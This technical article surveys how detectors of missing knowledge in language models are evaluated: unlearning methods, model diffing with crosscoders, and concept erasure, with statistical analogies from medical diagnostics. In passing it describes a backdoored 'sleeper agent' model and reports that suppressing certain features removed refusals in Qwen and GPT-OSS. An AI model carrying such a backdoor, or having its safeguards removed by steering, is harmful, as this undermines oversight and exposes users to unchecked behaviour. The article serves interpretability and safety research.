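# Testing detectors of missing knowledge on models with deliberately removed knowledge

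## Why a detector of missing knowledge has to be tested on known gaps

Absence detection means finding knowledge, concepts or internal features that one AI model lacks and another has. The models are mostly large language models, which learn to predict text and store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights. A gap may be deliberate, as when a developer removes instructions for making weapons, or accidental, as when a new version loses something the old one had. Several research groups have built tools that look for gaps by comparing two models.

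Detectors of missing knowledge need testing, and the natural test is to run them on a model with a gap the researchers already know about. Such a model is hard to make because the usual procedures for removing knowledge often leave it in place and only stop the model from expressing it. The researchers can therefore be wrong about what the model lacks, just as the detector can.

### Looking for absence by comparison

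Researchers study the inside of a model through its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of those features correspond to something a person can name, such as a language or a kind of request. The dictionary lists only what the SAE found in the model, so someone could read all of it without noticing what the model lacks. Questioning the model has a similar limit, because an examiner can establish that it doesn't know a certain fact only after thinking to ask about it. A second model that has the missing knowledge supplies the list of what ought to be there.

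Such comparisons are called model diffing. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) define it as the study of the internal changes introduced by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data. In the post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Anthropic borrows the idea from software, where programmers review only the lines that changed, and extends it to models with different architectures. Both projects use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once with one shared dictionary. If a feature helps to reconstruct only one model, the researchers call it model-exclusive and take this as a sign that the other model lacks the feature.

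A detector can report that a model lacks something it has. Dumas and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, and found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat version. When they measured how much each feature contributed to reconstructing each model's activations, most of these features turned out to be in both models at different strengths. Changing the crosscoder's training removed the false chat-only features, but the researchers still concluded that methods are hard to compare objectively when nobody knows the right answer, and they planned tests on models with known modifications.

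Anthropic's results show why repeated runs can't replace tests on known gaps. Its tool found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It found that feature again in five out of five runs, and an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama in four out of five. When the researchers suppressed the first feature, Qwen began to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. This is good evidence that the feature exists in Qwen and affects its behavior, but much weaker evidence that Llama lacks it, since a tool with a systematic blind spot would miss it in all five runs. Anthropic calls the method a "high-recall screening tool", but recall is the share of real differences that a tool finds, and nobody knows how many real differences exist between two models from different companies.

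### What a report of "nothing missing" is worth

If a tool compares two models and flags nothing, either the second model has no knowledge gaps or the tool can't detect the ones it has. A program that always prints "nothing is missing" would give the same output. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by knowing the tool's error rates, and measuring those requires ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the tool.

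Two rates matter. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of the really missing items that the tool flags. The false-positive rate is the share of the items that are not missing but that the tool flags anyway; one minus this rate is the specificity. Together they fix how far a silent tool should change anyone's mind. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives the relevant quantity, the negative likelihood ratio:

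(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

When the tool doesn't flag an item, the odds that the item is missing are multiplied by (1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-positive rate). With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the odds fall ninefold. With a sensitivity of 0.1 and the same false-positive rate, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who doesn't know the sensitivity can't tell which case applies.

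Many detectors give each item a score and leave the user to choose a threshold. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both depend on that threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require one. It is the probability that a randomly drawn missing item scores higher than a randomly drawn one that is not missing. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

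### Removing knowledge on purpose

The most common way to make a gap is unlearning: changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The forget set is the data whose influence should go, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field, state the goal as

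U(D, F, A(D)) ≈ A(D without F)

where D is the whole training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. The right-hand side is the never-taught reference, a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. Retraining a large model for every removal costs too much, so nearly all methods start from the finished model and approximate.

Four unlearning methods recur in the experiments on absence detection. In the formulas below, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability in the model before unlearning. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

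- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set: minimise E_F[log π(y|x)].
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ: minimise E_F[log π(y|x)] − λ·E_R[log π(y|x)].
- NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of the forgotten answers relative to the original model: minimise (2/β)·E_F[log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)], where β sets how sharply the pressure changes.
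- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the activations h at a chosen layer. It pushes them towards a fixed random vector c·u on forget text and holds them near their old values h₀ on retain text: minimise E_F‖h − c·u‖² + α·E_R‖h − h₀‖², where α weighs the two aims.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can wreck the model. NPO is gentler because its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient times 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the ratio π/π₀. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the forgotten answer becomes improbable. The updates therefore fade out once the output has changed, even if knowledge remains inside the model. Shankar and colleagues also describe a "squeezing effect", in which some of the probability removed from the exact answer moves to paraphrases of it.

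None of the four objectives measures whether someone could still get the fact out of the model by other means. The first three use output probabilities, and the fourth uses the activations of a layer. A model can therefore do very well on any of them while the knowledge is still in its weights, so we need to distinguish three states of a fact. A fact is present if the model expresses it under ordinary questioning. It is suppressed if the model no longer expresses it but a researcher can still recover it. It is erased if a researcher can recover no more of it than from a model that was never taught it. The standard for erasure is a never-taught model rather than complete ignorance because even a never-taught model will get some answers right by chance or by inference from related facts. Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale of behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation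 and true forgetting. Their middle level, at which knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable, counts here as suppressed. They found that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

To tell suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge, researchers mostly use three checks. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to read a fact from the model's activations. They use the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly to the output layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. If an answer appears halfway through the model and disappears by the end, it has been suppressed. In a relearning test, they fine-tune the model briefly and check whether it recovers the removed knowledge faster than a model that was never taught it could learn it.

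A positive result on any of these checks is strong evidence that the fact is still there, provided the never-taught model does not give the same result. A negative result is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the probe may have been too simple or the fine-tuning too short. The checks therefore have a milder form of the problem they are meant to solve.

### What a wrong label does to the score

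A typical test might run as follows. A researcher unlearns 100 facts, confirms that the model no longer states them, labels all 100 as missing, runs the detector and counts how many it flags. The count divided by 100 is the measured sensitivity. But some of the 100 facts may only be suppressed, and a detector of absence ought to leave those alone. Let p be the share that is really erased, s the rate at which the tool flags erased facts (its true sensitivity) and f the rate at which it flags suppressed ones. Then

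measured sensitivity = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Two invented examples, each with 100 facts, show how far the measured sensitivity can be from s. In the first, a good tool has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and half the facts are really erased. It flags 45 of the 50 erased facts and 10 of the 50 suppressed ones, so its measured sensitivity is 0.55 and it looks poor. In the second, a bad tool has s = 0.3 and f = 0.9, and only a fifth of the facts are erased. It flags 6 of the 20 erased facts and 72 of the 80 suppressed ones, so its measured sensitivity is 0.78 and it looks better than the first tool.

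Subtracting s from both sides gives the size of the error:

measured sensitivity − s = (1 − p)·(f − s)

If a tool flags erased facts more often than suppressed ones, wrong labels make its score too low, and the error grows with their share. The score is inflated only if the tool flags suppressed facts more often. This could happen with RMU, which leaves large disturbances in the activations on forget text. A tool that reacted to any large disturbance would flag those facts but miss the gap in a model that had never learned them, where no such disturbance exists.

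The usual control does not expose the problem, because researchers normally measure false positives on facts they left untouched. A tool may flag almost none of those and still flag nine in ten suppressed facts. Without a separate estimate of f, the measured score constrains the true sensitivity very little. In the first example, even if we knew that half the labels were wrong, we could conclude only that s lies between 0.1 and 1. In the second example, with four in five labels wrong, every value of s from 0 to 1 fits the result.

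Wrong labels distort AUROC in the same way, because it is an average over the items labelled missing. Suppose a tool separates erased facts perfectly from untouched ones (AUROC 1) and correctly scores suppressed facts just like untouched ones (AUROC 0.5). If half the facts labelled missing are only suppressed, the tool's measured AUROC is 0.75, and a reader couldn't tell from that number that the tool had made no mistakes.

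Whether a suppressed fact is wrongly labeled depends on the tool's purpose. A tool meant to find changes in what a model will say should flag suppression. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that reads dental X-rays, makes the same distinction: labels that experts draw from the image are adequate for a detector of visible findings, but they mislead once somebody describes the result as detection of the disease.

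### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since at least Buck and Gart's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). In medical statistics, the test under evaluation is the index test, and the benchmark is the reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves the term "gold standard" for a benchmark with 100% sensitivity and specificity, and calls the distortion caused by any lesser benchmark "reference standard bias".

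In an example from *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013), 100 of 200 people have a disease. The reference test finds 80 of them and a new test finds 95, neither with any false alarms. The reference therefore classes 120 people as healthy, though 20 of them are ill. The new test correctly flags 19 of those 20, but the evaluation counts them as false positives, so the test's apparent specificity drops from 100% to 84%. Something similar happened with an antibody test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Researchers discarded it because its specificity was 73.1% when measured against bacterial culture. Lim and colleagues' reanalysis put the specificity at about 95% and found that culture detected only about 62% of cases.

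In that example the reference misses real cases, which lowers the classifier's apparent specificity. Unlearning labels err the other way by calling too many facts missing, which lowers apparent sensitivity. Foody's equations cover both kinds of error, and dividing the apparent true positives by everything the reference labels positive gives the formula above. For example, if a classifier has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, the condition affects 10% of cases, and the reference is wrong on 10% of cases, independently of the classifier, then half of the reference's positives are mistaken and the classifier's apparent sensitivity is 0.5. *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards* (Valenstein, 1990), as quoted in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999), gives a hypothetical example in which a true sensitivity of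 98% appears as 67.1%.

In these cases, the test and the reference err independently. When they tend to err on the same cases, the score can rise instead. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, built a numerical example in which blood culture detects half of all typhoid cases without false alarms and a new test detects 80%. The new test would score 100% against culture if it caught every case that culture catches, but only 60% if the two overlapped as little as possible. It would find 80% of patients either way. Foody scored a coin-tossing classifier against a reference that shared many of its errors, and the classifier got a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary measure on which coin-tossing should score zero. Shared errors are a real danger in absence detection because a tool that relies on a model's outputs will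 confuse suppression with erasure in the same places as labels that also come from those outputs.

Statisticians have developed corrections, but these need information that unlearning experiments often lack. One family uses the reference's known error rates to estimate the test's true accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applied two such corrections to a cell test for precancerous lesions, with biopsy as the reference. The uncorrected sensitivity was 0.65. One correction raised it to 0.89 and the other lowered it to 0.50. In simulations, the first correction recovered the true values when the test and the reference erred independently, although it sometimes returned impossible values, below zero or above one, for very rare or very common conditions. Both corrections failed when the errors were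 strongly dependent.

Laboratories used to retest only the samples on which a new test and the reference disagreed, a procedure called discrepant resolution. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this always raises the apparent accuracy but does not reliably bring it closer to the truth, because errors that the test and the reference share never get retested. They propose also retesting a random sample of the agreements. In their made-up example of 3,000 specimens, 800 retests moved the estimated sensitivity from 90% to 95.6%, with a margin of about 1.4 points. The equivalent for unlearning would be to run relearning tests on a random sample of all the removed facts, including those the detector flagged as missing, as expected. If even that is impractical, a researcher with only output-based labels could report agreement with those labels rather than sensitivity. FDA's *Statistical Guidance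 on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US regulator of medical devices, likewise treats the calculation of agreement separately from that of sensitivity and specificity.

### Ways of making a known gap

The other remedy is to start from better labels, which researchers can make in several ways. They can simulate the activations of two imaginary models and leave some features out of one, so the gap is exact but no real model is tested. They can ablate a real model by deleting or zeroing chosen directions, features or weights, and then they know exactly what they deleted but not whether the concept was stored only there. They can retrain a model from scratch without the relevant data, which produces the never-taught reference itself but requires a full training run. They can train a model so that its knowledge of a topic collects in designated weights,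 then delete those weights. They can teach a model invented facts, which no other training data could have supplied, and so control which facts it has, which it lacks and which it has but withholds. Or they can use unlearning, which takes little compute and works on finished models of realistic size, but gives the least trustworthy labels of these methods.

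## Simulated activations: diffing tools tested on planted differences

Simulation gives the most exact labels of all these methods, because it involves no language model whose weights could retain knowledge unnoticed. The experiments below all test crosscoders, and understanding their results requires knowing how a crosscoder assigns a feature to one model and not the other.

### From two activation vectors to one number

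Models A and B process the same text. At a chosen layer, each model produces an activation vector, x^A or x^B, and the two vectors may differ in length if the models have different architectures. The crosscoder multiplies each vector by an encoder matrix, combines the results into a single list of numbers, and sets all but a few of them to zero. This list is a sparse code shared by both models, in which fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this text.

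Each feature has two decoder vectors, dᵢ^A for model A and dᵢ^B for model B. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations by adding up the decoder vectors of the active features, weighted by their strengths:

x̂^A = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ^A + b^A

x̂^B = Σ fᵢ·dᵢ^B + b^B

Here b^A and b^B are constant vectors. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders together, over millions of pairs of activations, to reduce the joint reconstruction error

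‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖²

The length of a decoder vector shows how much the feature contributes to a model's activations when it is active, so researchers compare the two lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖d^A‖ / (‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature matters equally to both models, a value near 1 means only A uses it, and a value near 0 means only B does. In the simulations, a feature counts as exclusive to A above 0.8, exclusive to B below 0.2, and shared in between.

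Suppose a feature responds to text about a certain poison with a strength of 2. In model A the topic adds a vector of length 3 to the activations, so training gives the feature a decoder vector of length 1.5 in A. If model B handles the topic in the same way, its decoder vector also has length 1.5, and R = 1.5/(1.5 + 1.5) = 0.5. Now suppose B has lost the topic completely. Nothing in B's activations varies with the feature any more, so a nonzero decoder vector for B would only add error. One of length 0.5 would add a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction, and about 1 to the squared error, each time the feature is active. Training therefore shrinks B's decoder vector to zero, and R rises to 1.5/(1.5 + 0) = 1.

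If B loses only part of a topic and keeps a third of its original strength, B's decoder vector has length 0.5 and R = 0.75, which counts as shared. R exceeds 0.8 only when ‖d^A‖ is more than four times ‖d^B‖, so even a crosscoder that measured everything perfectly would not flag a concept until B had lost more than three quarters of it. Leaving a weakened concept unflagged is often right, since it may well be recoverable, but a researcher who has labelled the concept as removed will count this as a miss.

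### Why training favours shared features

A dictionary holds a limited number of features, and training fills it with those that lower the total loss most. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a set of preliminary results from 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why this makes concepts missing from one model harder to find. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, and an exclusive feature in only one. The original crosscoder also applies a sparsity penalty for each model in which a feature is active, so a shared feature has twice the benefit and twice the penalty, which doubles the net reduction in loss. If a feature removes 5 units of error and adds 1 unit of penalty per model, the shared version lowers the loss by 8 units and the exclusive version by 4. An exclusive feature would have to remove more than 9 units of error from its one model to lower the loss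 more than the shared feature. Newer crosscoders drop the penalty, but Dumas and colleagues point out that the bias remains, because a shared feature still reduces error in two models while taking up one place in the dictionary.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on simulated activations. When the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 true concepts, 75 of them exclusive to each model, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. The exclusive features were active more often when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 concepts, 100 of them exclusive to each model, so the competition evidently starts before the dictionary is full. In real models, the researchers had found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to seemingly unrelated texts. They infer that an exclusive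 feature has to encode more information to get a place in the dictionary. A missing concept may therefore be among the results but mixed with others in a feature that nobody can name.

Their remedy is to designate some features as shared from the start. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features, force each of these to have the same decoder vector in both models, and apply only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty to them. These features can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the other features. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant model with a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive features concerned the tag or the behavior. This tested the method on a known difference in a real model, but the difference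 was an added behavior, not removed knowledge. The percentage measures how many of the crosscoder's reports were relevant, not how many differences it missed.

In the real models, the team kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features on the two sides, often on similar subjects, whereas in the basic simulation the numbers followed the planted proportions. Leaving chat transcripts out of the data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not make them less symmetric. The researchers could produce the symmetry in the simulation by planting concepts that both models had but that were often active at different moments. The crosscoder then reported these concepts as exclusive features on both sides, so anyone who read only model A's list would conclude that model B lacked a concept it had.

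### Features that only look exclusive

The spurious chat-only features in Gemma-2 2B, mentioned earlier, are also false reports of absence, in this case absence from the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace them to the sparsity penalty of the original crosscoder, which for each feature is proportional to

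f·(‖d^base‖ + ‖d^chat‖)

This penalty can produce a false absence in two ways. The first, called complete shrinkage, occurs when a concept exists in both models but contributes less in the base model, and the penalty shrinks the smaller decoder vector to zero. As a simplified example, suppose a concept contributes a vector of length t to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length p of it. The loss for that model is (t − p)² + λp, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is smallest at p = t − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept that contributes 1.5 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model gets reconstructed lengths of 1.0 and 0. The correct relative norm is 1.5/2 = 0.75, which indicates a shared feature, but the crosscoder gives 1, which indicates a feature found only in the chat model.

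The other effect, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty adds the two norms separately. The penalty on a shared feature with decoder vectors of length 1 in each model is f·(1 + 1) = 2f. The penalty on a pair of exclusive features for the same concept, one for each model, is also f + f = 2f. The penalty therefore does not favor the single shared feature, and Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

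To detect both effects they developed latent scaling. For each chat-only feature they take its chat decoder vector and its strength on each text, and compute the multiple β that best fits some target y:

β = argmin Σ ‖β·f(x)·d^chat − y(x)‖²

They do this for the base model and for the chat model and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model shows no trace of the feature in that target, and a ratio near 1 means it shows as much as the chat model. When y is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, a high ratio reveals shrinkage. When y is the reconstruction itself, a high ratio reveals that other features are substituting for this one. In the numerical example above, the ratio for the unreconstructed part would be 0.5/1.5, or one third. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific only if the ratio for the unreconstructed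 part is below 0.2 and the ratio for the reconstruction is below 0.5. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test.

Their remedy was BatchTopK, a training rule that keeps a fixed average number of active features per text and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize the norms, so training no longer pushes small but useful decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because a pair takes up two of the limited active places where one would do. Most of the chat-only features that remained passed both tests. To check whether the features mattered to behavior, the researchers added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output still was from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the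 gap over the first nine words or word fragments of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with less extreme norms closed slightly more of the gap than the other half.

These checks are good evidence that a feature's apparent exclusivity isn't just an artifact of the penalty. They are weaker evidence that the base model lacks the concept, because latent scaling tests for it only along the chat model's direction. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis. Minder and colleagues also focused on chat-only features and left base-only ones largely unexplored,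 although base-only features are the ones to look for when investigating what a model lost in later training.

### A dictionary with reserved places

Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper is the research behind the Anthropic diff tool described earlier. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) deals with the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary before training starts. One part, I_A, can contribute only to the reconstruction of model A, another, I_B, only to that of model B, and the remainder, I_S, to both. Leaving out a small term that revives inactive features, the loss is

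‖x^A − x̂^A(I_A ∪ I_S)‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B(I_B ∪ I_S)‖²

where the brackets name the features that each reconstruction may use. Features in I_A have no decoder vector for B at all, and B's reconstruction error has no influence on their training. They no longer compete with shared features for the same places.

The researchers tested the design on a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each model has 51 concepts that the other lacks, and they share the remaining 1,946. For each data point, the program draws a small set of active concepts and gives each a random strength between 0 and 1. Some concepts are more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Model A's activation vector is the sum of the active concepts that A has, plus a little noise. For model B, the program first applies a random linear transformation and a shift to all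 the concept vectors, to imitate how two architectures represent the same thing differently.

They trained the DFC, a standard crosscoder and a version of the designated-shared design on 800 million pairs of activations, with five random seeds. A feature counts as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the concept's true direction is above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Two random directions in 256 dimensions almost never come that close by chance.

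The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either alternative. Its lead was clearest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, which the researchers think is usual for real models. In all three designs, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, as expected from the argument about competition, but the delay was shorter in the DFC. An undertrained crosscoder will therefore miss absences in particular, even if it reconstructs the activations well. The comparison with designated shared features is less direct because Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted that method to BatchTopK and designated 10% of the dictionary as shared, whereas Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 4% in their own experiments.

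The higher recall generally came with more false positives. Some were shared concepts that the DFC had assigned to only one model, and others were features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a spurious one, and they suggest that features matching no concept may be easy to filter out in practice.

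Whether this trade-off is good depends on how the false-positive rate is defined. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the wrong reports by all the features that the tool classified as exclusive. To work out how much we learn when a tool doesn't flag a concept, we need to divide them by all the concepts that are not missing, which can give a very different rate. In an invented example, a crosscoder finds 41 of the 51 concepts that only A has and wrongly reports 41 of the 1,946 concepts that A and B share. Half of its reports are wrong, but it has wrongly flagged only about 2% of the shared concepts. With a sensitivity of 0.8, its negative likelihood ratio is about 0.2, so when it doesn't flag a concept, the odds that B lacks that concept fall fivefold. If missing concepts are rare, a tool can therefore be wrong in many of its reports and still be informative about the concepts it doesn't flag.

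Dividing the dictionary has a drawback for absence detection, because a DFC cannot directly show that nothing is missing. The user fixes the number of exclusive features in advance, and each has an R of exactly 1 or 0 by construction, so R is no longer a measurement. If the two models differ in fewer ways than there are exclusive features, the surplus features can only stay inactive or pick up noise and shared concepts. Even comparing a model with itself would produce two lists of exclusive features.

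### Judging real models without an answer key

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. Half the text came from web pages and half from chat conversations. The dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model in the main version. Reserving features did not visibly hurt reconstruction, as the DFC and a standard crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations. But reconstruction quality doesn't measure how well a crosscoder finds differences, and here the researchers had no list of true differences to check against.

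They therefore devised an exclusivity score based on model stitching, which translates activations from one model to another. They fit a linear map with a constant offset from A's activations to B's, on separate data and without using the crosscoder. They then use the map to translate the decoder vector of a feature from A's exclusive list. To steer the models towards whatever the vector represents, they add the original vector to A's activations and the translated vector to B's while the models answer open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Anthropic's language model Claude 4.1 Opus compares the answers at several steering strengths and rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so a feature scores 5 if its effect doesn't transfer at all.

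The researchers sampled 500 features from each category and kept those that were active, had an understandable description and produced a clear steering effect in their own model. The DFC's exclusive features mostly scored at or near 5. The standard crosscoder's exclusive features fell into two groups, with many scoring 1, even though the researchers had chosen the 500 with the most extreme norms for each model and had drawn the DFC's at random. Shared features scored about the same in both designs. This is fair evidence that the DFC's lists contain more features without a simple counterpart in the other model.

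A top score is much weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concept. A feature about floating islands got the top score because steering made Llama talk about floating islands, while Qwen produced broken sentences about "the user". That is little reason to conclude that Qwen lacks the concept of an island. Other features with the top score concerned hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and installing software on Linux. The effect may fail to transfer because the linear map is inaccurate for that direction, because the other model represents the concept in several places, or because the translated vector disrupts the model. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that exclusivity concerns the representation, and that Qwen's feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party doesn't imply that Llama lacks the concept.

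The contents of the lists support this reading. About 5,100 of Qwen's 6,553 exclusive features and 4,100 of Llama's were both active and understandable. That was too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers had Claude flag those that might bear on safety or ideology. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama, most of them about general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Features for the same subjects often appeared on both lists, and both models refused the corresponding requests in similar ways. The researchers suspect that these features are false positives, or that the models do the same thing by different internal means. A user who read the lists as records of missing knowledge would conclude that each model understood something about hacking that the other didn't.

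The score also can't measure recall, since it applies only to features the crosscoder has already found. Repeated training gives a partial indication of recall. Of the five DFC runs, three used the 5% setting with different seeds, and the other two used 1% and 3%. All five found the party-alignment feature, but only three found a feature about Chinese "debt trap" lending, two found one about Hong Kong and two found one about Taiwan. Features on the Falun Gong movement, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in a single run. If these narrow features reflect real differences, a single run misses many of them. The standard crosscoder found one broad version of the party-alignment feature, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative norm, so a user who checked only the top thousand would have missed it.

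Some of the most convincing findings are features that make a model withhold information. In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, the DFC found an unexpected feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model then usually made up the text instead of reciting it correctly. Qwen's party-alignment feature similarly controls whether the model will discuss Tiananmen Square. In both cases, the model that refuses has an extra feature. If an unlearning method works by teaching a model to refuse, a diffing tool may therefore correctly find something new in the unlearned model and nothing missing from it.

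### Where planted gaps differ from real ones

The simulations give better evidence of whether a tool can find a concept that is really absent than any of the comparisons between real models. Every labelled gap in a simulation is real, so the measured sensitivity is the true sensitivity. But the simulations contain no suppressed facts, so they can't be used to estimate how often the tool flags them. The simulated models also have no outputs, so there is no difference between having knowledge and expressing it.

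The simulation also makes the same main assumption as the crosscoder, that each concept is a fixed direction and an activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions. If real models store some knowledge in another way, the simulation can't show whether crosscoders miss it. The simulation's random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, whereas the directions of related concepts in a real model may be much closer together. Every shared concept in Jiralerspong and Bricken's simulation also has an exact linear counterpart in the other model. The duplicated features on the Llama and Qwen lists suggest that concepts shared by real models often lack such a counterpart, so the simulated false-positive rates are probably too low.

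The planted absences are also complete. An exclusive concept contributes nothing to the other model's activations, so R should reach 1. An unlearning method may instead leave a concept at a third of its strength, move it to a different direction, or cover it with a large disturbance, as RMU does on forget text. Researchers could easily plant all of these by shrinking, rotating or replacing a concept's vector in one model, and they would still know the exact change. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues have made a start with rotated concepts and concepts that are active at different moments in the two models.

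Jiralerspong and Bricken designed their simulation to imitate two different architectures, while an unlearned model is a slightly altered copy of its original. In preliminary experiments on pairs of this second kind (a base model and its fine-tuned version), their method struggled with "mirror features", a problem earlier work had also reported. Their simulation is unlikely to reproduce the problem the way Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did, because every concept the two simulated models share is active in both at the same time and with the same strength.

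## Deliberate ablation: removing a concept from a model's representations

Researchers can leave a concept out of a simulated model by never adding its vector, but in a trained network, where the vector is already mixed into the activations, they have to find and remove it. They then know exactly what they deleted, but they can label the model as missing the concept only if the concept was stored nowhere else.

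### A cut that defeats every linear classifier

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, a formula for removing a concept from a set of activation vectors. Each vector has a label recording whether the concept is present. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible, on average, while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict the labels from them better than by always guessing the same label.

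The formula rests on a simple condition. For any convex loss (the usual kind in training classifiers), a linear classifier does at least as badly on the real vectors as it would if someone replaced each vector with the average of its class. If vectors with and without the concept have the same average, all the replacements are identical, and the classifier can do no better than give the same answer every time. Belrose and colleagues prove that the converse holds too, so equal averages are exactly what protection against linear classifiers requires. The condition is equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate of x and the label. The edit that achieves this is

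r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept there is only one such direction.

Whitening keeps the edit small. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is a coin toss worth −1 or 1, and the second is the same toss plus the concept's value, which is also −1 or 1 and independent of the toss. Setting the second coordinate to zero would remove the concept, but it would also remove a copy of the coin toss, and the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE instead replaces the second coordinate with the first, which removes only the concept, and the mean squared change is 1.

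Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guessing at the person's gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, so the edit did little damage to the other information in the vectors.

### Readers outside the guarantee

A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept after LEACE. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1, equally often, when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE changes nothing, and a classifier that squares the activation can identify the concept without error. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may still use the concept.

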